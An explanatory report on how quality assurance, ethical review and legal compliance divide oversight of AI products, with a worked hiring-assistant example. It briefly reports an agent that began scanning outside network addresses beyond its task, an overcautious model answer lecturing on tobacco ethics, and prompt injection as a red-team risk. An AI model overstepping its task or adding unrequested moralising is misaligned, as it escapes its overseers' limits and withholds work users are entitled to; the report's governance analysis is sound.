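# Quality assurance, ethical review and legal compliance as human roles in AI product development

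## Four kinds of human work and the failures each should catch

An AI product is software that contains a trained model, such as a chatbot, a search tool or a program that sorts documents. People do four kinds of work to check these products before and after release. User tailoring is fitting a product's outputs to its users' tasks, language, knowledge and circumstances. Quality assurance is checking that the product does what its requirements say, reliably enough for its use. Ethical review is judging whether a product or use is acceptable to the people it affects, even if it works and is lawful. Legal compliance is finding out which laws apply to the product and producing evidence that it meets them.

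Each of these is a layer, meaning one kind of human review with its own question, its own evidence and its own power to demand changes. Companies stack the layers in the hope that what slips past one group of reviewers will stop at the next. (The hope fails where several groups miss a defect for the same reason, a shared blind spot.)

Much of this work is new as a profession. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in industry who do "responsible AI", the usual term for work on fairness, safety, privacy and the like. In the earlier studies, individual advocates typically started the work, and some developers found biases in their models by accident. Studies since 2023 describe fixed procedures and dedicated jobs such as ethics specialist and policy analyst. Even so, more than 120 of the papers report that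 companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Only nine included participants from Asia, so the evidence is mostly Western.

### From idea to monitoring

The first step in developing a product is to decide what it is for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls this step risk planning: the company states the intended use, identifies the likely users and decides how much risk it will accept. The paper covers the most capable general-purpose models, but planning first also makes sense for less capable products, because testers cannot call an output wrong until someone has written down what a correct one would be. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, assigns this job to a product manager in its guidance *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*. The product manager sets the requirements, considers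 the effects on individuals and stays responsible until the company retires the product.

Next, engineers either train a model or take one that another company has trained and configure it by writing its instructions, connecting it to data and adding filters. Experts in the field where the product will be used, such as doctors or lawyers, may join them. Testing follows, then a decision on release, then monitoring for as long as the product is in service. The stages overlap a good deal, and if test results are bad, the product goes back to the engineers.

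Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the sequence for an image generator, MAI-Image-1. The developers first identified the main risks as explicit violence, nudity and content that raises child safety concerns. They filtered harmful material out of the training data. They then tested the model without external safeguards, found that hostile prompts could still produce some harmful images, and used the results to tune the safety systems around the model.

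At Microsoft, different people do this work. Product teams assess their own work, and a central red team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses, ran more than 100 operations in 2025. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, and a separate programme handled over 450 "Sensitive Uses", where the stakes for individuals are high. After release, incident teams work from playbooks on 13 topics. These are the company's own counts of reviews. The number of products changed or stopped by review would be a better measure of protection.

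*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) provides a matrix of stakeholders and development stages but leaves the cells empty because levels of responsibility may differ from system to system. However, Deng and colleagues found that companies mostly involve users late, once the core features are final, and indirectly, through intermediaries such as user researchers.

### An assistant for recruiters

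Suppose a software company builds an assistant that ranks job applicants, and a retailer with shops in Ireland and Poland buys it. Applications arrive in English or Polish, and for each vacancy the assistant gives the retailer's recruiters a single list, ranked by how promising the applicants are. Under EU law, the software company is the provider, the body that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name. The retailer is the deployer, the body that uses the system professionally.

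The recruiters are the users. The applicants are affected people, who never use the product and may not know that it exists. A recruiter with three hundred applications wants a short list by noon, while an applicant wants somebody to read what she wrote. The software company learns what the recruiters want without any special effort, because the retailer pays for the assistant and its recruiters can complain about it, but it has to make an effort to learn what the applicants want.

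### Who asks what, and on what evidence

In user tailoring, product managers, designers and user researchers find out what users are trying to do and whether the output helps them do it. They interview users, review complaints and watch people work, and they can demand a change in the requirements or the design. Watching the recruiters might show, for instance, that a ranking without explanations is useless to them, because a hiring manager will ask why an applicant ranked fourth.

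Testers and engineers in quality assurance take the requirements as given and test whether the product meets them and how often it fails. For example, they might give the assistant the same application in both languages and compare the ranks. Testing across languages is sensible because Microsoft reports that it is still working on reliable performance in languages that are poorly represented in typical training data. Quality assurance staff can send a defect back for repair and, where management has given them the authority, hold up a release.

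Ethical reviewers ask whether affected people could reasonably accept the product. They may be ethics specialists, policy staff or a committee from several departments. They work from an impact assessment (a structured record of the product's purpose, the people it affects, its possible harms and the planned safeguards), research on similar products and, ideally, what affected people tell them. They can demand safeguards, a narrower use or no product at all, if the company has given them the power to do so. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme covers foreseeable uses with a consequential impact on somebody's "life opportunities", which very likely include hiring tools. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the team behind such a use must notify a central Office of Responsible AI and take additional governance steps.

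Ethical reviewers can easily ask about the wrong people. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* pairs its fairness principle with a question about allocating opportunities in ways "fair to the humans who use it". Taken literally, this covers the recruiters who use a hiring tool but not the applicants. Reviewers also can't safely rely on their own instincts. In one survey that Deng and colleagues describe, AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the general public leaned towards safety and privacy.

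Legal compliance is the job of lawyers, compliance officers and data protection officers. They ask which laws apply to the product in a given market, and what evidence would prove to a regulator or court that it complies. They read contracts, test reports, technical documentation and records of where the data came from. They can insist on a missing document or a change to the product, or advise keeping it out of a country. At the multinational beauty company in *BeautyGuard* (2025), legal managers and IT risk staff sit on the committees that evaluate proposals for AI products.

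To tell which kind of work a person does, it is more reliable to look at the question she has to answer, and what she can do if the answer is bad, than at her job title. One of the practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) is a compliance lead who runs safety tests before release, and the ICO notes that one person may cover several functions in a small organisation. Some firms assign building, advising and auditing to separate people, an arrangement called the three lines model.

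For the hiring assistant, the layers divide the possible failures roughly like this:

| Layer | Failures its reviewers should catch | Instance | Failures outside their view | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User tailoring | The product does not fit the users' work | Recruiters get ranks without reasons and cannot defend their choices | Harm to people who do not use the product | Recruiters like their short lists, which leave out good applicants with unusual careers |
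| Quality assurance | The product departs from its requirements or works unreliably | An application drops forty places when its author writes in Polish | Requirements that are themselves wrong | The assistant meets its target of matching past hiring decisions, which favoured friends of the staff |
| Ethical review | Harm to affected people from a product that works and is lawful | The assistant ranks people by how eager their letters sound | Errors that show up only in measurement | A committee approves a sound design, and the finished version misreads Polish dates |
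| Legal compliance | Breaches of law and missing proof of compliance | The retailer does not tell applicants that it uses the assistant | Harm that no law forbids, and plain uselessness | The paperwork is complete, and recruiters ignore the rankings because they are no help |

### Why one layer cannot stand in for another

Dividing the work makes sense only if no single review can replace the others. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. AI Standards Hub's summary, also titled *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, gives the group's position that each property is "necessary but not sufficient". Legal compliance, ethical review and quality assurance match the three properties fairly closely, while user tailoring has no separate counterpart. The group's position is a statement of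 principle, and products that met one of these requirements but failed another are better evidence for it.

ROSS Intelligence developed an AI search tool for legal research using material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. On 29 September 2026 a US appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld a ruling that this use infringed copyright. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. Testing the search results would not have exposed the problem, because it lay in the source of the training material. Careful lawyers might have missed it too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters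 v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the law wrong, and when experts disagree that much, compliance reviewers could only have predicted how the court would rule.

A lawful product can also do harm, for example a chatbot that behaves like a friend. In most places no statute limits how affectionate it may be, and a lonely person who talks to it every night may well rate it highly. A product team that counts return visits would record this as a success. But Microsoft lists emotional dependency and misplaced trust among the risks of conversational AI, with children and other vulnerable users most exposed. Its new Sensitive Interactions Policy requires techniques to prevent humanlike behaviour and sets boundaries to help users avoid "emotional entanglement". This is weaker evidence than a court ruling, since a company's policy against a harm does not establish how common the harm is, but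 it gives reviewers grounds to object to a lawful product.

Legislators catch up with some harms, but slowly. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 December 2027 as the date the rules for those uses will start to apply, under a timeline revised in October 2026. A company that waited for the rules before thinking about applicants could sell hiring software for more than six years after the proposal without considering them.

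New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as a "one-stop shop", a phrase quoted in Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that when reporters tested the bot, its answers suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. The bot also could not give the minimum wage. The mayor at the time conceded some errors and promised improvement, and officials added disclaimers and improved some answers. The bot stayed up until early 2026, nearly two years after the first reports, when a new mayor who called it "functionally unusable" had it taken down. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

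Although the advice was unlawful, the missing work looks like quality assurance. Testing with a few dozen questions whose answers were known from the city's own rules would have exposed the problem before launch. A disclaimer may limit the city's liability, but it doesn't protect a waiter whose employer has read that taking a cut of the tips is fine.

Because the layers overlap in subject, companies can easily treat work in one as a substitute for work in another. With bias in the hiring assistant, for example, a tester can measure the gap between English and Polish applications, and a lawyer can say whether a gap of that size amounts to discrimination, but neither finding settles whether applicants should have to put up with it. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which many practitioners used measurement in place of judgement. They ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding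 what the metrics meant, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. In regulated fields, including human resources, other studies found firms that wrote fairness testing into their formal requirements but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

### Reviewing a product and supervising its decisions

All four layers concern the product as a whole. Supervising the product's individual decisions once it is in use is a different job, although people often call both jobs "human oversight". The ICO calls the person who does this second job an "implementer", who considers the model's output together with other evidence and decides how to proceed. For the hiring assistant, the implementer is the recruiter.

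For this second job, *Article 14* of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Supervisors must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For recruitment tools, both sets of duties start in December 2027.

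Reviewers and supervisors see different evidence. A tester with two thousand applications can notice that the Polish ones rank lower on average, and her finding can change the product for everybody. A recruiter sees one vacancy at a time. She may rescue an applicant whose gap in employment has a good explanation, one that no test set is likely to contain. But she is unlikely to notice a pattern across vacancies, and she probably never opens the application ranked 280th. So "a person makes the final decision" is a poor reply to a reviewer who is worried about the ranking. The Act directs supervision in particular at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements.

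Supervision also depends on developers' earlier choices. In Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an assistant that carries out tasks for its user, sensitive actions wait for the user's explicit approval, so somebody first had to decide which actions count as sensitive. The hiring assistant's developers must similarly decide whether the list shows every applicant and whether a recruiter can move somebody up it. Supervision can also help developers find defects. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs record each time a recruiter moves an applicant up the list, and most of the applicants she moves wrote in Polish, the provider's testers have a defect to investigate.

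## Assigning roles and routing projects to reviewers

Suppose the provider's testers confirm that the hiring assistant ranks Polish applications lower than English ones, and a new version is due out on Monday. If the company hasn't settled in advance who decides whether to release it, the decision will probably fall to whoever promised a customer the Monday release. So for each serious risk a company needs to name an owner, who works to reduce the risk and answers for the result, and a challenger, who checks the owner's work and is free to disagree with it. It also needs to say who can stop a release when the two disagree.

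### The three lines model

Many companies divide this work by the three lines model. The people who build and sell a product form the first line and are responsible for its risks. The second line consists of specialists who advise the first line and who monitor and challenge how it handles risk. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors rather than to the executives.

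In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) writes that the model's origins are unclear but dates its rise to the financial crisis of 2007–2008, after which banking regulators began to recommend it. He cites a 2015 survey in which 75% of internal auditors said their organisation followed the model.

In 2020 the Institute of Internal Auditors revised the model and dropped "of defense" from its name, partly to show that managing risk helps a company reach its goals as well as avoid harm. The more important change for AI review is that the lines are now roles rather than departments, so one team, or even one person, can hold both first-line and second-line duties. Although the lines are numbered, people in all of them work at the same time. A company misreads the model if it treats the lines as successive gates where builders hand their risks over to reviewers. Builders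 stay responsible for those risks however many reviewers have looked at the product.

Only the auditors have to be independent of management. The IIA describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", even where the people who hold them report directly to the board. Auditors are independent because the board hires and fires the head of audit and because they have free access to people and data. An auditor who has recently run the company's compliance programme is not independent of it and cannot vouch for it, so the board has to bring in a qualified outsider.

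### Schuett's version for AI companies

Schuett found no sign in public documents that big technology companies or AI research labs had adopted the model by 2023, though the big companies seemed to have internal audit departments. He proposes a way for them to adopt it. At the lowest level, the manager of each AI product, or the lead researcher on each project in a lab, would own its risks. The executive in charge of product development or research would have ultimate ownership. Schuett advises against splitting ultimate ownership between two executives, because that can dilute it.

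The reviewers in his scheme are mainly the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process. He writes that risk teams at big technology companies mostly deal with dangers to the business, such as lawsuits and bad publicity, so their remit would have to grow to include harm to society. The same is true of internal auditors. Research labs usually have no internal auditors and would need to appoint at least one.

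Schuett expects the model to help in three ways. It could expose risks that nobody covers, either because no one is responsible for them or because two teams each assume the other is handling them. (With the hiring assistant, testers might leave the gap between languages to the ethics reviewers as a fairness question, while the reviewers assume the testers have measured it.) Auditors could also find practices that look good on paper but don't work, which he considers one of the best arguments for the model. And the board would get information that the executives had not selected.

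Schuett admits that the evidence is thin. He found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, and he calls his case for it theoretical. The available evidence concerns only internal audit. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample is small, and a recent audit may make managers feel safer even if it hasn't reduced the risk.

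The critics Schuett cites list more problems. Companies reward builders for profit, reviewers are too close to the builders and often lack the skill to challenge them, and reviewers may not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show. The critics also warn of false security because, as two of them put it, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". This is nearly the opposite of Schuett's claim that the model closes gaps, but both could be true, since naming a single owner closes a gap and adding a reviewer with a vague task lets the owner rely on someone else to catch problems.

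Schuett replies that most depends on how a company applies the model. That is plausible, but it also makes the model hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on how a company applied it. A company can still use the model to find missing roles, but it shouldn't treat a completed chart as evidence that its products are safe.

### Where each person fits

The table combines the IIA's description with Schuett's and adds placements for testers, whom neither of them discusses in detail.

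| Person | Usual place | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager, engineer, user researcher | First line, as owners of the risk | Nothing, as long as they build the product |
| Tester in the product team | First line | A move to a central team with its own head |
| Central test team or red team | Second line | Taking over the repair of the defects it finds |
| Ethics reviewer | Second line | A seat on an ethics board independent of management, which can do third-line work |
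| Lawyer or compliance officer | Second line if she only advises | Responsibility for making the product comply, which puts her in the first line |
| Internal auditor | Third line | Recent responsibility for the work under audit |

The IIA lists quality assurance among the second-line roles, but a tester who reports to the product manager fits that description poorly, because he sets her priorities and writes her appraisal. This does no harm for most defects, since both of them want the product to work, but it becomes a problem when a defect would delay the launch. For example, she may find that applications drop forty places in the ranking when they are written in Polish, while the summary that reaches others mentions only "minor variation between languages".

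The company could move her to a central team, but she would then sit further from the engineers and hear about changes later. It would be less disruptive to leave her where she is and send her full results to a reviewer outside the product team, who can rerun a sample. That also addresses the complaint that reviewers see only what builders show them. At Microsoft, product teams generally attack their own products to find weaknesses, and the company checks that work when it assesses whether a product is ready to launch. Microsoft told the OECD in 2025 that a central red team, independent of the product teams, takes over for products the company has designated as high risk. Independent testing therefore depends on someone having classified the product correctly.

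Lawyers pose a different problem because they may have to review their own advice. For example, a lawyer might tell the product team in March that a short notice to applicants will satisfy the law, then have to decide in June whether that notice is good enough for her to approve the release. Nobody has the job of challenging her. A large company can have a second lawyer sign off on the first one's advice. A small company can pay an outside firm to do this for the few products where a mistake would be serious, and keep the original advice on file for an auditor. The same problem arises with an ethics reviewer who helped design the safeguards.

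Ethics reviewers are also the group that Schuett and the IIA disagree about. The IIA lists "acceptable ethical behavior" among second-line responsibilities. Schuett observes that ethics, policy and technical safety teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk, and he thinks companies should arguably not give them second-line duties. But his objection rests on how these teams see their job, and he suggests workshops to change that. Leaving them out looks worse for ethical review, because a risk manager who has spent her career on lawsuits would then judge whether applicants should have to accept being ranked by how eager they sound.

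### Who can stop a release

The second line's tasks in the IIA's model are expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, none of which includes the power to stop a release. A company that adopts the whole model can therefore still ship a product over the objections of all its reviewers, unless it grants that power separately.

A company can set some rules in advance for when work must stop. Microsoft, for example, has committed to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk in a highly capable model that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Such rules are hard to argue with under deadline pressure, but someone still has to judge what counts as sufficient mitigation.

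In cases the rules don't foresee, a sensible arrangement is to let the reviewer refuse and let one named executive overrule her, in writing and with reasons. The executive keeps ownership of the risk, and the auditors can review a list of overruled refusals. A reviewer with an unconditional veto takes over part of the decision. She would be close to joining the first line under Schuett's test for lawyers, which depends on decision power, and someone else would need to challenge her decisions.

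### The division of responsibility in the EU code

The EU has set out a similar division for developers of the most advanced AI models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for many products, but only those that may pose systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale harm, for example from AI that helps with biological weapons or acts outside human control. The code would not cover the hiring assistant, but it might cover the model the assistant is built on.

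Signing the code is voluntary, but the obligations behind it are law. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission has said that, for companies that have signed, it will focus on whether they follow the code.

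The code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They pass parts of it down to the managers of particular products or research areas.
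- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one other executive, for example a chief risk officer, who also sees to the risk assessments.
- **Assurance** belongs to somebody like the head of internal audit, who tells the board or another independent body whether the whole arrangement is adequate and draws on outside auditors where appropriate.

A signatory that follows this pattern to the extent its risks require can presume that it has met the commitment. A company can use other arrangements, but it would have to justify them.

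The four parts correspond to the board and the three lines, but the IIA lets a company blend first-line and second-line roles. Under the code's pattern, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce that risk. At smaller companies, a single board member can take on most of the oversight, and the board itself can periodically assess the risk process instead of setting up an audit function.

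The code also covers resources and culture, which may matter more than the organization chart, because a company can quickly assign roles on paper and still have staff who are uncomfortable raising concerns. People with risk duties must get appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information. Suggested signs of a healthy risk culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, people using the internal reporting channels, and the company acting on the reports.

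### From registration to escalation

Reviewers can only assess projects that reach them, so a company needs an intake process, which starts with registration. Every AI project needs an entry in a central list that gives its purpose, its owner, the people it affects and the model it uses. The list has to include software that the company buys. Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, gained a chapter on deploying other companies' AI applications only in its latest revision. Teams that deploy such an application check whether the use is permitted and, once they have a plan, record the application's intended uses, context and known limitations in an internal registry. Products that a company builds itself are best registered before design starts, while they are still easy to change.

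The entry also has to stay current. Serine (2026), in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?*, asks who decides whether a process is still acceptable after a vendor changes the model inside a product that a company already uses. If the registry names an owner, the company at least knows whom to ask.

After registration, teams complete a screening questionnaire. At Microsoft, employees answer a small set of fact-based questions, and software then routes them to the requirements that apply. Asking for facts is sensible because most teams think well of their own product, and questions with checkable answers leave less room for that bias than asking whether the product is high risk. For the hiring assistant, the questions might be whether the output affects who gets an interview, whether the product processes data about people who don't use it, and whether it can act before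 a person confirms.

The revised Standard defines the requirements to which the software can route projects. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on it. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), core requirements always apply, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, including the most capable models, agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and emotionally sensitive conversations. When a new danger appears, the company can add a scenario without rewriting the whole Standard.

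The answers put the project into a risk tier, which determines how much review it gets. Microsoft's categories show the idea, though they don't form a simple ladder:

- **Restricted uses** are subject to specific limits set by the company's Office of Responsible AI. Under the Standard's chapter on deployment, a deployment in a restricted category cannot go ahead.
- **Sensitive uses** can go ahead after additional review. Besides effects on legal status or life opportunities, the triggers are significant physical or psychological injury and possible restrictions on human rights. Microsoft gives the examples of a safety alert system in a factory and of cameras in public places that could discourage people from assembling.
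- **Unsupported uses** are foreseeable uses for which the company did not design or test the product, or which it advises customers to avoid.

The label "unsupported" marks the edge of what the reviewers looked at. The hiring assistant's provider might list the selection of staff for redundancy as unsupported, because it tested the assistant on applicants and never on employees. In a bad year somebody at the retailer may want to do exactly that. The retailer should then treat it as a new project and start again at registration. (Whether a use counts as high-risk in law is a separate question, and a company's own tiers don't answer it.)

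A project's tier and subject determine who reviews it. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork went to sensitive-use review because it acts as an agent. The sensitive-use team and the central red team identified the main risks, including hostile instructions hidden in content the assistant reads. The product team then ran the evaluations and built the safeguards. For example, Cowork refuses to evaluate the performance of individual employees. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group of customers in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

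Copilot Health answers medical questions, so it needed different reviewers. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries helped evaluate it. One risk they identified was that users leave out important details. Somebody who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long-haul flight, and a reviewer without medical training might well see nothing wrong with a reassuring answer. In both cases, people outside the product team helped define the risks, while the product team did much of the measuring. This is efficient because the product team knows the product best, but it leaves that team in charge of much of the evidence.

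Escalation is for disagreements and cases that no rule fits. Microsoft has "champions" for responsible AI in its product groups, division-level leaders above them, and a council of corporate vice presidents above those leaders. The council holds quarterly oversight meetings under president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and the heads of the programme regularly brief a committee of the board. Since 2025, a separate programme has given early guidance on capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as assistants that retain information about their users.

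Quarterly meetings work for changing policy but are too infrequent to settle a dispute over a release due on Monday, so a company also needs a faster process. For the hiring assistant, the reviewer and the product manager might each write a page, and a named executive might decide within two working days. The release should wait for that decision, because if it went ahead by default, the product manager would have an incentive to delay his page.

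### How many reviewers the work needs

Microsoft's yearly counts of more than 450 sensitive-use cases and nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews probably overlap, because a product like Cowork can belong in both.

To show the staffing such a number requires, this example uses 2,500 reviews a year and assumes that each takes 12 hours of a reviewer's time. The 12-hour figure does not come from Microsoft. A full-time year of 52 weeks at 40 hours has 2,080 hours.

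2,500 reviews × 12 hours = 30,000 hours
30,000 hours ÷ 2,080 hours per person ≈ 14.4 people

So the work needs about 14 full-time reviewers, without allowing for holidays, illness or other meetings. At a more realistic 1,600 hours of review per person, it needs about 19. Even 19 is barely enough, because launches cluster before conferences and at the end of a quarter, and a team sized for the average week falls behind in busy ones.

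Suppose submissions double to 5,000 a year and the staff stays the same. About 96 projects arrive each week and the reviewers finish 48, so the queue grows by 48 a week. If the reviewers take projects in order, the wait for a new project grows by a week every week. After 13 weeks, 625 projects are waiting, and a project that arrives that day will wait 13 weeks before a reviewer opens it. After a year, the queue holds 2,500 projects and the wait is a year.

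A review team's caseload could plausibly double. Microsoft's sensitive-use team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, so the 450 in the latest year are roughly twice the yearly average before that. The mix of cases has also changed, with more than 30% of recent ones involving agents or similar autonomous features. Reviewers who learned to review on chatbots may need longer for those cases.

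The company can hire another 14 people or shorten the reviews. Cutting every review to six hours would clear the queue in theory, but a hiring tool would get no more review than a feature that suggests slide titles. Risk tiers are a better way to save time. If 4,000 of the 5,000 projects get a light check of two and a half hours, those checks take 10,000 of the 30,000 available staff hours, which leaves 20 hours for each of the other 1,000 projects. The original staff can then handle the workload and give the serious cases more attention than before.

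The saving depends entirely on sorting projects into the right tier. Each serious project placed in the light tier gets 17.5 fewer hours of review than it should. The mistake lets the product team launch sooner and shortens the reviewers' queue, so nobody involved has an immediate reason to complain.

### How wrong routing shows

A team can understate what its product does without lying. Engineers who built the hiring assistant may describe it as a tool that sorts documents, because that is what their code does. Serine complains about phrases such as "assist investigators" and "improve onboarding", which sound fine in a memo but are useless when something has gone wrong. A reviewer can check for understatement by comparing the team's questionnaire answers with the sales material. If the team has told reviewers that the product "organises files" and told customers that it "finds your best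 candidates", the sales material is probably more accurate.

Splitting a product across submissions is harder to spot. The same product could arrive as three submissions, one for software that extracts text from CVs, one for a scoring function and one for a screen that displays lists. Each might pass a light check, although together they rank people for jobs. Teams may do this innocently, since they often build in pieces. But Microsoft observes that the risk from agents increasingly depends on how people combine models, tools and permissions. Reviewers can therefore assess every part correctly and still miss the risk. The registry can help if each entry lists the components it uses and the products it feeds. Several submissions from one team within a few weeks, all with the same customer or launch date, deserve a joint review.

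Splitting also distorts the statistics, because a company that reviews one launch as five features reports five reviews. When the yearly count rises, the cause may be more products, better coverage or smaller pieces, and an outsider can't tell which from the count alone.

Other signs of misrouting appear only across many projects. If a team's products never reach the sensitive tier, while similar teams send a tenth of theirs there, the team may be designing cautiously or shading its answers to avoid review. If teams often change an answer after seeing which tier it leads to, the company should look at what they changed. Incidents are the clearest sign, but they come late. When a light-tier product harms somebody in a way that belongs on the list of sensitive triggers, either the team answered wrongly or the questionnaire lacked the relevant question.

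Microsoft has added quality control to its routing to gain confidence that assessments fit the product. A company can check its routing with little effort by drawing a random sample of light-tier projects and having a second person sort them again without seeing the first result. Suppose she checks 100 of the 4,000 light-tier projects and finds that six belonged in a higher tier. The best estimate for the whole tier is then 240 misrouted projects, and the true number probably lies between about 110 and 500. At an hour each, the checks take 100 of the 30,000 hours.

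The six projects need the full review they missed, even if the products are already on sale. If several teams misread the same question, it needs rewriting. Punishing every wrong answer would teach teams to send everything to the top tier, and the queue would return within weeks.

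## Turning users' needs into requirements for the product

When the software company registers its hiring assistant, the entry for purpose will probably repeat the retailer's request for "a short list of the best candidates". Nobody can test that, because "best" could mean the most experienced applicants, those most likely to stay a year, or those who most resemble last year's hires. Without further guidance, an engineer will pick whichever is easiest to compute. Somebody has to turn the request into requirements, which are statements precise enough for a tester to show whether the product meets them.

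The product manager decides which needs the product will serve, based largely on what user researchers learn from its intended users. Subject experts, in this case experienced recruiters, judge what a good output looks like, and translators check that the requirements and examples mean the same thing in each language. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a paper on requirements for explaining a system's outputs, describes turning needs into verifiable specifications as "manual and error-prone".

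### From watching the work to a written specification

The researcher starts by watching people do the task without the product, because in interviews people leave out the steps they do by habit. A recruiter may say that she looks at experience first. After watching her work for an afternoon, the researcher might notice that she actually checks weekend availability first, because a shop needs supervisors who can work at least some Saturdays.

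Next, the team collects real requests, because invented ones tend to be too tidy. For a chatbot, these are the questions users type. For the hiring assistant, they are past vacancies with their applications, which the team may use only as far as privacy rules allow. Real applications include CVs submitted as photographs and letters that switch from Polish to English. The team should add some rare cases by hand, because a random sample of a hundred applications may contain none.

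Subject experts then write examples of good and bad outputs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) recommends a small number of short examples close to a difficult boundary, usually with an acceptable answer beside an unacceptable one. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. In the acceptable answer, the model simply writes the plan, while in the unacceptable one it first raises the ethics of selling tobacco. For the hiring assistant, a good reason for a high rank might be "two years as a shift supervisor, page 1 of the CV", and a bad one "shows real passion for retail". Recruiters might well like the bad one, so the experts need to write down why it is bad. If two experienced recruiters disagree about an example, the team needs to settle the disagreement before the engineers start.

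The rules and examples make up a behaviour specification, a written description of how a model should and should not respond, for use in training and testing. OpenAI's standard for a rule is that one reader can take a realistic request and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. A team can test a draft this way in an hour, with one person writing ten answers from it and another marking them. The wording needs work wherever they disagree. "Be fair to applicants" would fail this test, while "never give the tone of a letter as a reason for a rank" would probably pass.

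Finally, users try a rough version on their own work, and the team revises the specification.

### What practitioners report

Turning needs into requirements takes more revision than a list of steps suggests. For *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 people who build AI agents, 26 of them developers or engineers. Twenty-two worked in Europe, eight in Canada and six in the United States. Their teams seldom fixed requirements at the start. They scoped the need, built a version, watched how it behaved and then revised the requirements. Because a model can answer the same input differently each time, they specified acceptable behaviour rather than an exact output. Much of this stayed unwritten, including, in one participant's example, the shared expectation that the model has to work well, which is never fully spelled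 out.

Teams often discovered missing requirements through failures. One team reviewed its failure cases and added a rule against unfounded confidence, and the product manager delayed the release. In another project, an agent meant to analyse logs followed its "analyst" persona too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside network addresses. Probably no one would have thought to forbid that in advance. In one small, well-defined project, however, the first simple specification remained adequate.

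So a company should plan for several rounds of revision. But a team can learn only from failures it sees, and several details in the interviews suggest that these teams saw a limited range. One participant's test sets often came from an AI model, and such a set is unlikely to include the kitchen-table photograph. The client usually had the final say on whether the product was good enough. One developer never spoke directly even to the manager. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that companies involve users late and through intermediaries, and an applicant is even further from the team than a user. The interview study relied on what participants said and did not examine any specifications or prompts. Its researchers also expect their account to fit heavily regulated fields less well.

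In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, in fields including healthcare, law and education. The paper separates three decisions that teams tend to treat as one: which quality matters, how to measure it, and what result is good enough. In an older study it cites, practitioners asked about their quality goals talked about perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In another, a survey at Microsoft, 46.5% of respondents said they chose their metrics ad hoc.

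For the gap between Polish and English applications, the quality is equal treatment of the same application in either language. The measure is the difference in rank between the two versions, and the criterion is the largest difference the company will accept. Setting that limit means deciding how much unequal treatment is tolerable, so an engineer shouldn't set it alone.

Product managers increasingly use AI for this work too. For *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer*, Steghöfer (2026) interviewed eight product owners at XITASO, a German software firm where he is head of research. Seven used AI to tidy their lists of planned work, for instance by adding acceptance criteria, the conditions for calling an item finished. One used it to check, without waiting for a meeting with the developers, whether a requirement was feasible in the existing code. That saves time but removes a conversation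 in which a developer might have pointed out that the team had misunderstood what users needed.

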